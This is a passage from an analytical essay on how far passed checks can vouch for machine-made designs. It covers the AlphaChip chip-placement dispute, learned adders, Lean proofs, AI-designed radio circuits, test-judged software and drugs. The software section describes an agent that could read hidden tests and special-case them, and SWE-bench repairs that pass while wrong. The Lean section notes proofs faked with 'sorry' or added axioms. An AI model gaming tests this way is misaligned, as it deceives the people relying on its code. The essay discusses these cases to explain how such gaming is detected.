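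The updated assessment supports Google on this point. With the newer code and a 7 nm version of Ariane, useless starting positions did no harm, and the wires were 3 to 7% shorter than with the commercial tool's positions.

### Results on nine cases

For the update, Cheng and colleagues placed the same three designs in the earlier 45 and 12 nm processes and in ASAP7, an academic 7 nm process. They also improved the annealing program, which now runs 80 searches at once and pauses at regular intervals to replace the worse layouts with copies of the best eight.

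They compared annealing with the AlphaChip network that Google had pre-trained, after further training on each design:

- Annealing used less wire in seven of the nine cases.
- Annealing had a lower proxy cost in six.
- AlphaChip had better TNS in six by the researchers' count, although their table of results shows it ahead in only five.

Human experts did better than AlphaChip on every final measure in five of the six cases with larger designs. In the sixth, MemPool at 45 nm, the human layout was worse only in standard-cell area, by less than 0.1%.

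BlackParrot at 45 nm shows how large the differences could be. The computing figures count one GPU as ten ordinary processors:

| Method | Wire (m) | Power (mW) | TNS (ns) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 47.8 | 4,822 | −1,203 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 4,569 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
| Annealing | 28.9 | 4,512 | −3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 4,485 | −868 | 0.31 |
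| Cadence's placer | 23.1 | 4,429 | −356 | 2.64 |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 4,470 | −322 | – |

In the table, annealing uses less wire and power than pre-trained AlphaChip but has about twice as much negative slack. Cadence's commercial placer beats both on every measure listed. It used the least wire in eight of the nine cases and had better total negative slack than pre-trained AlphaChip in six.

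Goldie and colleagues called the comparison with Cadence's placer unfair because they believed the placer came out years after their method and might have built on it. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested the placer's 2019 and 2020 versions, on Ariane at 7 nm, and got similar layouts. The *Nature* authors did not have to beat a tool that their software licences kept them from naming in public, but a company choosing a placer would want to know how AlphaChip compares with it.

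Google's objection about pre-training was partly right. On BlackParrot at 45 nm, the pre-trained network used 31% less wire than one trained from scratch. That gain may be smaller than it looks, because each figure comes from one run and the older code had averaged 37.9 m of wire from scratch. On MemPool at 7 nm, training from scratch failed repeatedly, while the pre-trained network produced a layout. On Ariane, pre-training saved little time, contrary to Google's result. The 2023 test probably underrated AlphaChip on large designs. With pre-training, AlphaChip used about 2% less wire than annealing on MemPool at 45 and 12 nm, but annealing used less in the other four cases with larger designs.

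### Luck and the proxy cost

AlphaChip and annealing both make random choices, so a second run can give a different layout. Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane at 7 nm, and annealing ten times. These are the averages, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Measure | AlphaChip, from scratch | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Wire (m) | 1.008 (0.015) | 0.898 (0.005) |
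| Power (mW) | 504.9 (1.3) | 503.7 (1.2) |
| TNS (ns) | −160 (88) | −94 (33) |

The difference in wirelength is far too large to be due to chance. The timing results are much less certain. AlphaChip's TNS ranged from −60 to −355 ns on the same design, so a single run is weak evidence of which method is better.

This affects the count of timing wins. The main comparison on this design counts as a win for pre-trained AlphaChip, which had a TNS of −105 ns against −141 ns for annealing. But that annealing run had the worst TNS of the ten annealing runs, and the average of the ten was better than AlphaChip's figure. Repeated runs of pre-trained AlphaChip might also have averaged better or worse than −105 ns. Markov makes the same criticism of the *Nature* paper, which reported timing improvements on only five blocks and did not test whether they could be due to chance.

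One reason timing varies so much is that neither program tries to improve it, since the proxy cost ignores slack. To find out how well the proxy cost predicts the finished layout, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip placements of Ariane at 7 nm and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking by each final measure. They used the Kendall rank correlation:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

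Thirty layouts form 435 pairs. Proxy cost and final result agree on a pair if the layout with the lower proxy cost also has the better final result. The correlation between proxy cost and wirelength was 0.40, which means they agreed on about 70% of pairs. For worst slack (WNS), the correlation was 0.05, which means agreement on about 53% of pairs, little better than chance. For power, the correlation was 0.32.

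Goldie and colleagues criticised the 2023 version of this test, which gave similarly weak results. They point out that the correlations with most final measures were positive, and that useful training objectives, such as next-word prediction in language models, often correlate only weakly with the real goal. They also object that Cheng and colleagues included only placements with a low proxy cost. This objection is fair, because leaving out bad placements tends to lower a correlation, and the proxy cost may be good at telling a terrible placement from a decent one. The updated test also left out the high-cost placements.

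The search returns a placement with a low proxy cost, but among such placements the proxy cost barely predicts which will be fastest. This weakens claims about timing for annealing as much as for AlphaChip. It also means that a better search may not produce a better chip, which is why Markov expects that more computing time would barely improve either method's final results.

### What the update leaves open

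Cheng and colleagues list the criticisms of their 2023 work and report that no gap remains for any of them. That seems too strong, mainly because they still could not test TPU blocks. Google pre-trained its released network on 20 TPU blocks, and new ones may resemble those 20 much more than BlackParrot or MemPool does. AlphaChip could therefore beat annealing on Google's chips and still lose to it on other designs.

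The 7 nm tests also have limits. ASAP7 is not a real factory process, and although the update includes Google's public version of Ariane for a real 7 nm process, the file lacks the timing and layout data needed to finish the design. On a 532-macro version of that design, annealing's estimated wirelength was 12% shorter than pre-trained AlphaChip's, after 10 hours instead of 189. The test was relevant because Google had said in its addendum that it used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros, but the test did not measure final power or speed.

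Google now also recommends placing the standard-cell clusters with DREAMPlace, a faster analytical placer, instead of the force-directed method from the *Nature* paper. Cheng and colleagues left this version out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the 2021 claims. They put its results for three designs in their online repository. Their main results therefore don't measure the best version of AlphaChip available today.

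Each side has accused the other of withholding data. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the 45 nm netlists behind the 2023 results and never received them. Cheng and colleagues now say all the code, scripts and data for the updated paper are public, although the foundry's confidentiality rules still limit what they can publish about the 12 nm cases. Several outside researchers have reproduced their annealing results.

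Google has published AlphaChip's training code and a pre-trained network, but not the pre-training data, the TPU blocks or its own annealing program. Without the pre-training data, outsiders can't rule out that a test circuit was also used in pre-training. Markov suspects that the TPU blocks used for pre-training in *Nature* were too similar to those used for testing, which Goldie and colleagues deny. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no one outside Google who had published a reproduction of the *Nature* claims.

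The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told Communications of the ACM that people can't say Google's claims are wrong, but the company could have published evidence from public benchmarks. The magazine asked Google for such results and did not get them. A failure to reproduce a result is weaker evidence than a disproof, especially when the original test cases are secret. But Google made the claim and has the data, so it is reasonable to expect it to supply the evidence.

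### Google's blind comparison

Google's best evidence is a May 2020 comparison on 20 TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues say it included AlphaChip, human experts and the latest versions of two leading commercial placers. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the finished layouts by their final measurements, without knowing which method had produced each one. Seven other experts reviewed the rankings before the methods were revealed.

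AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. It beat the other on 15, lost on one and tied on four. AlphaChip had the best layout most often, followed by the human experts.

The test was well designed. The blocks were real, the engineers knew what each one needed, and hiding the methods prevented favouritism. Having these engineers rank the layouts also avoided choosing fixed weights for power, speed and area. If AlphaChip and the first commercial placer had been equally good, 13 or more wins out of 17 would happen by chance only about one time in 40.

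But Google has published only the scores. Outsiders don't know the size of the differences, the settings of the commercial tools or how many attempts each method got. If someone tuned AlphaChip for weeks and ran the other tools once with default settings, the ranking could be reported honestly and still be misleading. The study also didn't include the stronger annealing program, which nobody had written about yet. The study is some evidence that AlphaChip did well on TPU blocks in 2020, and the only published results on those blocks that contradict it are the disputed ones in "Stronger Baselines".

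### What a tape-out proves

Google also points to its products. Goldie and colleagues report that the company taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. They say AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation. Google adopted another seven layouts in Axion, a processor for its data centres. In a blog post quoted in DCD's *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, Google credits AlphaChip with better layouts, a faster design cycle and higher-performance chips.

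A tape-out is strong evidence that a layout was acceptable. Google's engineers had to be satisfied that it met the requirements, and a serious mistake would have been extremely expensive.

Use in manufactured chips is much weaker evidence that the layout was better than the alternatives, because the company manufactures only one layout of each block. Suppose a block may use at most 850 mW. AlphaChip's layout uses 840 mW, passes signoff and goes into millions of working chips. If annealing would have produced a layout that used 825 mW, nobody could tell from those chips. To find out, someone would have had to run annealing on the same block and finish that layout with the same tools.

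Google may have made such comparisons. If its engineers chose AlphaChip's layout over a finished human one because it measured better, that is evidence that it beat the human layout, but not that it would beat methods they didn't try. Engineers may also choose a layout that is only as good as the human one because it saves them several weeks of work. The rise from 10 layouts to 25 could reflect better quality, saved time or growing familiarity with the tool, and Google has not published measurements for individual blocks that would show which.

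Markov suggests that Google could have used the layouts even if they were mediocre. Companies often use their own tools even when others are better, and most chips have some blocks that don't limit the overall speed, where a mediocre layout does little harm. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project that matters far more to Google than a research paper. They also say that the TPU team was slow to trust the method. Their reply makes it unlikely that Google knowingly used bad layouts, but even a careful team could use a layout that is 2% worse than one it never saw.

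### No allegation of failed signoff

Neither Markov nor Cheng and colleagues allege that an AlphaChip layout failed signoff at Google or that a chip containing one didn't work. Markov makes serious accusations about the evidence in the *Nature* paper, including cherry-picked results and misreporting, and Goldie and colleagues deny them. Someone could accept all of Markov's technical criticisms and still think the layouts are safe to manufacture.

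Some layouts in the academic tests would fail. In 2023, three layouts of MemPool at 45 nm still had DRC violations after routing: about 5,000 for AlphaChip, 31,000 for the analytical placer AutoDMP and 45,000 for annealing. The layouts from human experts and Cadence's placer had none. In the updated tests, the only finished layouts with violations were those of MemPool at 7 nm, where a layer that blocks routing covered a few of the macros' pins. This caused fewer than 200 violations with each placer.

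None of the layouts in the nine updated cases met its clock target, so none would have passed timing signoff at that speed. The comparison can still be fair, because each method had the same target. A production team would have slowed the clock or kept working on the layout, but the tests measured how close each method came to the target after one automatic run. They didn't measure how good the layouts could become if engineers kept working on them.

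### Results from 2026

Researchers have kept developing learned placers, but mostly without revisiting the original comparison. Chen and colleagues say that these placers often produce worse layouts than experts do, and attribute this more to the reward than to the learning method. *EGGPlacer* (2026) describes the resources needed for training as a major challenge for placers like AlphaChip.

*DiversePlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes early learned placers, including AlphaChip, as slow and often weak at producing legal layouts or handling large designs. Its own program is designed to avoid relying too heavily on estimated wire length, an imperfect proxy for layout quality. The program first searches for placements with short estimated wires, then gives a bonus to placements that are almost as short but arranged differently. Engineers can run several of these through the later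 tools and pick the best result. On one test circuit, the placement with the shortest estimated wires was not always the least congested.

Open contests make comparisons easier because everyone works on the same circuits. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) reports that no reinforcement-learning method reached the top five in a 2023 contest. In 2026, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the start-up Partcl held a contest on the IBM circuits. They scored entries by average proxy cost and did not allow macros to overlap. The winning team averaged 0.9507, according to naveenvenkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. If the contest calculated the cost as Cheng and colleagues did in 2023, this is far below RePlAce's 1.46, so even the best of those earlier results left a lot of room for improvement. But the contest did not score power or timing.

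General AI agents can now place macros too. In *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (2026), the Nova-Silicon Team tested several agents, including its own system, on an industrial design with 99 macros. The team scored the layouts from 0 to 100, mainly on timing and congestion, before detailed routing and signoff. An engineer's earlier layout scored 91.88. The team's own system averaged 57.97 over eight layouts and reached 81.09 on its best. The best general-purpose agent, which ran GPT-6 Astra, produced four layouts with no overlaps or macros outside the boundary, but their scores ranged from 17 to 65.

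## Machine-made designs in other fields

Google's engineers could manufacture AlphaChip's layouts while other people disputed their quality, and the same thing happens in other fields where a program makes something that nobody can explain. How much a passed check shows in those fields depends on the four premises behind signoff: a full specification, a check that uses only the design and that specification, soundness, and no tampering by the maker. Adders and formal proofs come close to meeting all four. Radio circuits meet them less well, followed by software judged by tests and then drugs.

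### Adders found by learning

An adder is a circuit that adds two binary numbers, and its speed depends mostly on how it handles carries. In 0111 + 0001, the carry from the rightmost column travels through the next two columns before it reaches the leftmost. A circuit that adds one column at a time has to wait for each carry, so a 64-bit adder built this way is slow.

Faster adders describe each column by two bits. The first, g, is 1 if the column generates a carry by itself, because both its digits are 1. The second, p, is 1 if the column would pass on a carry from its right, because at least one of its digits is 1. Two neighbouring groups of columns combine into one by this rule:

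(g, p) ∘ (g′, p′) = (g + pg′, pp′)

Here + means "or", and (g, p) belongs to the group on the left. A carry leaves the combined group if the left group generates one, or if the right group generates one and the left group passes it on.

The bracketing makes no difference to the result, just as (2 + 3) + 4 equals 2 + (3 + 4). If x₀ to x₃ are the pairs for four columns, the carry out of the last column comes from x₃ ∘ x₂ ∘ x₁ ∘ x₀. A circuit can compute this from right to left, which takes three operations one after another. It can also compute x₃ ∘ x₂ and x₁ ∘ x₀ at the same time and then combine them. This is faster because it takes only two steps, but the circuit is larger because it needs a fourth operation to get the carry out of the third column.

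For 32 columns there are up to 2^465 such circuits, or about 10^140. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained at Nvidia to search among them. Each move adds or deletes one operation. If another operation then lacks an input, the program adds the missing piece, so every circuit along the way is a logically correct adder.

This guarantee covers only the plan. Other tools turn the plan into a netlist and adjust it for speed, and a bug in those tools could break the logic. An ordinary equivalence check against the formula a + b would catch such an error, and adders are much easier to check this way than multipliers. The specification is also about as complete as a specification can be, since everyone agrees on what the sum of two numbers is.

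At equal delay, the adders that Roy and colleagues designed with machine learning needed up to 16.0% less area than the best earlier designs for 32 bits, and up to 30.2% less for 64 bits. In both cases, the largest saving came at a demanding speed target. At most targets, the 32-bit saving was between 2 and 8 percentage points. The team also tested seven of its adders in an 8 nm process with a commercial tool. These were smaller and faster than the tool's own adders at every target except the fastest. The learned adders beat the designs they were compared with, but this does not prove that they are the best possible. The team left out power because simulating it took too much computing.

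One PrefixRL experiment bears directly on AlphaChip's proxy cost. PrefixRL normally gets its reward from synthesised circuits, which takes about 36 seconds per 64-bit design. The team also trained a version on a simple formula, in which every operation has an area of 1 and a delay that grows with the number of operations it feeds. The resulting adders scored better on this formula than everything an earlier annealing program had found, with 11.7% less area at the shortest delay. After synthesis, they still added correctly, but a design that Jack Sklansky published in 1960 could be both smaller and faster.

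### A circuit rewritten by AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve edits program text, so its edits are not guaranteed to keep a program correct. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores candidates. A language model proposes changes. The system compiles and scores each one, and returns only correct, high-scoring programs to the pool from which the model draws its next attempts. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that the method suits problems whose solutions a computer can evaluate.

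In 2025, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported that DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had rewritten part of the hardware description of a TPU. The change removed unneeded bits from a circuit that does arithmetic for matrix multiplication. The TPU's designers confirmed that the new version was correct.

A change like this is easy to check if someone has written down the assumptions about the inputs. Suppose a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps the sum in nine bits. If neither number ever exceeds 100, the sum is at most 200, which fits in eight bits, so the ninth bit is always 0. A checker that tries every 8-bit input will reject a version without the ninth bit, because 255 + 255 needs nine bits. It will accept the change only if the specification includes the limit of 100, and then someone has to confirm that the inputs never exceed that limit.

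The rewrite's benefit was less certain than its correctness. According to DeepMind's own paper, the synthesis tools further down the flow had independently found the same saving, so the rewrite improved the source text but might not have made the finished chip any smaller.

### Proofs checked in Lean

In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a theorem and its proof are both code. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

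The day after the Unique Games proof was released in October 2026, Aaronson reported that it had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant. Moshkovitz had to ask an AI model what one central component was supposed to achieve, and the model pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper. A human referee might well have sent such a manuscript back, but the writing has no effect on whether Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

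Some of these proofs are also far too long for anyone to read. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to interpret such results. Anthropic had asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he refused to say anything about its correctness until the code had compiled. His own computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which compiled it. Such a check still counts, but it gives outsiders less reassurance because hardly anyone has the equipment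 to run it.

Checking a Lean proof also carries a risk that DRC normally doesn't, because the proof is code that runs on the checker's computer, while a layout is inert data. Code from an AI could in theory delete everything on that computer, so Buzzard put the files in a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine.

Proofs can also be faked in simpler ways. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that fills a gap in an unfinished proof, and it lets users add axioms, statements it accepts without proof. If someone adds the theorem itself as an axiom, Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, therefore count a formal proof as successful only if it uses neither "sorry" nor extra axioms. A program can easily detect both. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, which covers ten results that OpenAI released in August,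 describes a file listing the axioms behind each main theorem and instructions for repeating the checks.

Xena mentions that Lean has had a kernel bug that made it unsound. Checking the same proof with a second, independently written kernel makes such a bug much less likely to go unnoticed.

The October release allows a rough comparison between checked and unchecked proofs, because about 45% of its 722 papers came with some Lean code. Three papers have since been withdrawn over a sign error, and none of them included Lean code. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 papers that needed repairs within days, which they consider normal for research at this level.

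### What the formal statement means

The kernel checks that the proof proves the formal statement. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem people care about. Buzzard gives this example, which looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

If a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't require the numbers to be positive, it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, because no proof of the false statement could compile. A mistake that makes the statement true but easier to prove than the intended one is worse. For example, if someone added the condition that the exponent must be a multiple of 4, Lean would accept a proof that Fermat could have written in the 17th century.

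Some statements take far more effort to confirm than others. In September, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery. For the August results, a reader has to check twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

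One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions just to state it. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers Axiom's success in proving the statement the best evidence that it is right. That argument has some force, since a careless error in a definition usually makes such a theorem false, but formal proof was supposed to make this kind of indirect evidence unnecessary.

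Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems in the October release that came with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but it published the code next to the papers, so a hurried reader could easily assume that it did.

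The written arguments are also in dispute. Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its formal proof in Lean. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so no program can translate every text faithfully. Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found similar mismatches at OpenAI, at Axiom and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs. The group has built a tool, HumanLean, that writes formal proofs in a form people can follow. Reviewers found no mismatches in the nine papers they tried it on.

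A mismatch matters less when the formal statement is right, because the theorem is then true even if the paper describes a different or faulty argument. Leonardo de Moura, one of the people behind Lean, makes a similar point in Cole's report, saying that mistakes in stating a problem are serious, while a discrepancy in the proof is less worrying if the result stands. The general theorem of Bastounis and colleagues doesn't change this, since a person can still read nine lines and decide what they mean, but it is a reason to distrust a paper's prose, which is what other mathematicians would want to learn from.

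By then the main argument had moved from correctness to understanding. In September, Tao (2026) posted a declaration by 25 Fields Medallists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving them a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new insight, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false verdicts will replace that process.

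In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the October release industrial pollution because human attention is limited. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they haven't fully understood, so a stock of verified results gives them more tools. Neither argument depends on finding an error in a proof. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to fund workshops on understanding major AI results.

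### Radio circuits designed by neural networks

At the frequencies that car radar and fast wireless links use, much of what a circuit does depends on the shape of its metal. A patch of metal can filter a signal, split it or match one transistor to the next. Designers have traditionally started from a few regular shapes, such as coils and straight lines, and adjusted their dimensions. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* explains that this is laborious because the metal and the transistors affect each other so strongly that engineers have to design them together.

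In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras reversed the design process by starting from the behaviour they wanted and letting a program find the shape. The specification consists mainly of scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal passes between each pair of connections, and how much bounces back, at each frequency. A neural network predicts these figures for a given shape. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for a design in minutes by varying the shapes, keeping those whose predicted figures best match the specification, and varying them again.

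The results look random to an engineer. The lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

Such a design relies on two layers of prediction. The neural network approximates an electromagnetic simulator, and the simulator approximates the behavior of the physical metal. Searching through many designs makes the network's errors more dangerous. If its predictions are off by up to 5% in either direction, the candidates with the best predictions among thousands will tend to be ones whose performance it overestimated. Engineers can guard against this by running the simulator on the chosen shape and then measuring a manufactured chip.

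Karahan, Liu and colleagues manufactured a few of their designs, and the chips worked. The predictions were therefore accurate enough to design from, at least in those cases, but there were too few chips to show how often the method would fail.

*Deep learning based inverse designed millimeter wave passives* (2023), which came slightly earlier, described a power amplifier that handled several gigabits per second. More recent prototypes from Sengupta's group have beaten the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta. This claim needs the same care as AlphaChip's, because a circuit with better bandwidth can still be worse in some respect that the comparison leaves out.

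Measurement is in one way a better check than anything in signoff, because it tests the real chip rather than a model that may leave out some of the physics. But it covers only the chips, temperatures and frequencies that somebody measured. An amplifier might meet every requirement between 30 and 50 GHz but oscillate at 5 GHz, where the specification sets no limit and nobody measured. Engineers also need to know that the next thousand chips will behave like the first. They have good reason to expect this of a metal shape, whose behaviour follows from well-understood equations, but much less reason to expect it of a circuit like Thompson's, which depended on the quirks of one piece of silicon.

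A long search is enough to produce strange shapes that nobody can explain, even without a neural network, as happens with simulated annealing in chip placement. Researchers at the University of Southern California have used an algorithmic framework to make power amplifiers with over 30% efficiency, according to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026). Electronics For You describes what appears to be the same framework, which divides the chip into a three-dimensional grid across several metal layers and keeps changing the pattern while a simulator scores it. Unlike learned methods, it needs no training data, but its layouts also resemble QR codes.

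Nobody in this field can prove that a design is the best possible. The abstract of a 2026 IEEE IMS talk, *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design*, argues that there is no reason to believe the traditional approach is optimal. That is fair, but the same is true of the AI-enabled approach.

### Software judged by tests

AI agents write a great deal of software, and people usually check it by running it on test inputs. Suppose we ask an agent for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and test it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that returns "yes" for every multiple of 4 gives the right answer all three times. But it is wrong for 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

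Wang, Pradel and Liu measured how often this happens in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the report and the code, writes a repair, and succeeds if the repaired program passes certain tests. The researchers examined the passing repairs from three leading agents of the time.

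The first finding arose because the benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed when they fixed the bug themselves. When the researchers ran the developers' full set of tests, 7.8% of the repairs failed even though the benchmark had counted them as correct.

Next, they generated new tests to reveal differences in behavior between an agent's repair and the developers' own. They found a difference for 29.6% of the repairs that had passed. A difference isn't necessarily an error, since a bug report may not specify how the program should behave in every case. But when the researchers inspected repairs that behaved differently, they judged 28.6% certainly wrong. Altogether, they estimated that the benchmark had overstated the agents' success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

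Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are weak evidence of how often today's agents are wrong. But a better agent doesn't fix the weakness in the check. Because a wrong program can pass its tests, it still matters who wrote the program, and it is reasonable to require fewer tests from a developer with a good record than from a stranger.

Two more premises are doubtful for ordinary software. The specification is often a few sentences in a bug report, and the tests are only somebody's interpretation of them. An agent may also be able to read or edit the tests. If it can see that the tests for a leap-year function include 2100, it can add a line that returns "no" for 2100 and leave the function wrong for 2200. Hiding the tests and forbidding the agent to change the test files both make this harder.

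Where failure would have serious consequences, programmers can prove properties of the code instead. They then need a formal specification, and a person still has to confirm that it is the right one. Most software has no such specification, and developers mostly discuss how many tests are enough and how much of an agent's code a person should still read.

### A proposed drug molecule

Programs also design molecules that might become drugs, and some of the early checks on them are excellent. Chemists can confirm that they have made exactly the intended molecule and measure how strongly it binds to its target, usually a protein involved in the disease. If a program wrongly predicts strong binding, chemists can easily detect the error in the laboratory, however the program made the prediction.

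But a molecule that binds perfectly to its target can still damage the liver, break down before it reaches the right organ, or fail to help because its target has little to do with the disease. Tests on cells and animals catch some of these failures, but they can also mislead. In 2006, six volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody designed by conventional means, at 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six became critically ill within hours.

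Only human trials can test whether a drug is safe for people, and they take years. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter these trials are never approved. One molecule from a generative AI system, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, has come fairly far. In 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a trial of it as a treatment for a serious lung disease. Patients on one of the doses gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some. The trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, so it could reveal common side effects but not rare ones or those that take longer to appear.

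Even a large drug trial is only a sample, so it can miss a rare reaction. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a certain fatal reaction. If the true rate of the reaction were p, the chance of no cases would be (1 − p)^3000. For p = 1/1,000 this is about 5%, so the trial is good evidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. But if the rate were one in 2,000, there would still be no cases in the trial about 22% of the time, and the drug would kill about 500 of every million people who took it.

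The four premises fail almost completely for drugs. Nobody can list in advance every way a molecule might harm someone. The result of a clinical trial depends on much more than the molecule's design, including who takes part and for how long. The company that made the drug normally also pays for the trial, although regulators review the plan beforehand and the data afterwards. A trial still works the same way whether a chemist or a neural network designed the molecule. Most of the argument about AI in this field is about whether its molecules succeed in trials more often than others, which will take many more completed trials to settle.

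### The cases compared

| Case | Does the specification state what is required? | Does the check read only design and specification? | Is the check sound? | Is the check safe from the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixRL adder | Yes, for its function | Yes | Very nearly | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve's circuit rewrite | Yes, if it includes the limits on inputs | Yes | Very nearly | Yes, if the final check is separate from the search |
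| Lean proof | Only once a person has confirmed the statement | Yes | Very nearly | Yes, in a sandbox and without extra axioms |
| Radio circuit | For the listed frequencies and conditions | No, it measures sample chips | Only for what somebody measured | Yes |
| Software judged by tests | Partly | Yes, apart from the choice of tests | No | Often not |
| Drug molecule | No | No, it depends on the people in the trial | No | Partly, through regulators |

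In the first three cases, a result that is valid but not the best doesn't endanger anyone. An adder that is 30% larger than necessary wastes silicon but still gives the right sums, and a clumsy proof is still correct.

For a drug, quality and safety are largely the same thing. If two approved drugs work equally well, but the first kills one patient in 1,000 and the second kills one in 10,000, the second is better even though both passed their trials. To find out which is better, doctors need trials that compare the drugs with each other and not only with a placebo.

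For some radio circuits and software, performance beyond the specification can affect safety, depending on where people use them. If a weaker amplifier reduces the range of a car's radar from 200 to 180 metres, the radar may still meet its specification, but at 30 metres per second the driver has about two thirds of a second less to react. A weaker amplifier in a home router doesn't create this risk. Similarly, a rare fault in photo album software is an annoyance, but in insulin pump software every reduction in the fault rate prevents injuries, even below the specified limit.

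## Whether a passed check can stand in for understanding

People can use an adder or a proof that they don't understand because checking it takes much less work than producing it. Some AI researchers think checking is easier than producing for enough tasks that we could safely use the work of AI systems far more capable than we are. Others think this is true mainly of unusually tidy tasks, and not of the most important ones.

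### The case for relying on checks

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, calls the difference in effort between solving a problem and checking a solution the asymmetry of verification. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), he gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve, although anyone can quickly check a completed grid. A team of engineers might need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but a layperson can soon tell whether the site works.

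Wei doesn't claim that checking is always easier than doing the task. Adding two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work to check as to do, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it was good for people would take years. Preparation can make checking easier, though, as an answer key does for a maths test. Similarly, a foundry's rule file took years of measurements to write, but a program can now use it to check any layout.

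Wei's "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score closely tracks quality and can rank solutions. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. The Lean proofs of 2026 roughly fit this prediction.

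Macro placement meets only some of these conditions. The proxy cost is quick to calculate and ranks placements, but it predicts chip speed poorly among good placements.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, base a proposal for AI safety on checking. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
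- A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. This can be a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of a violation.

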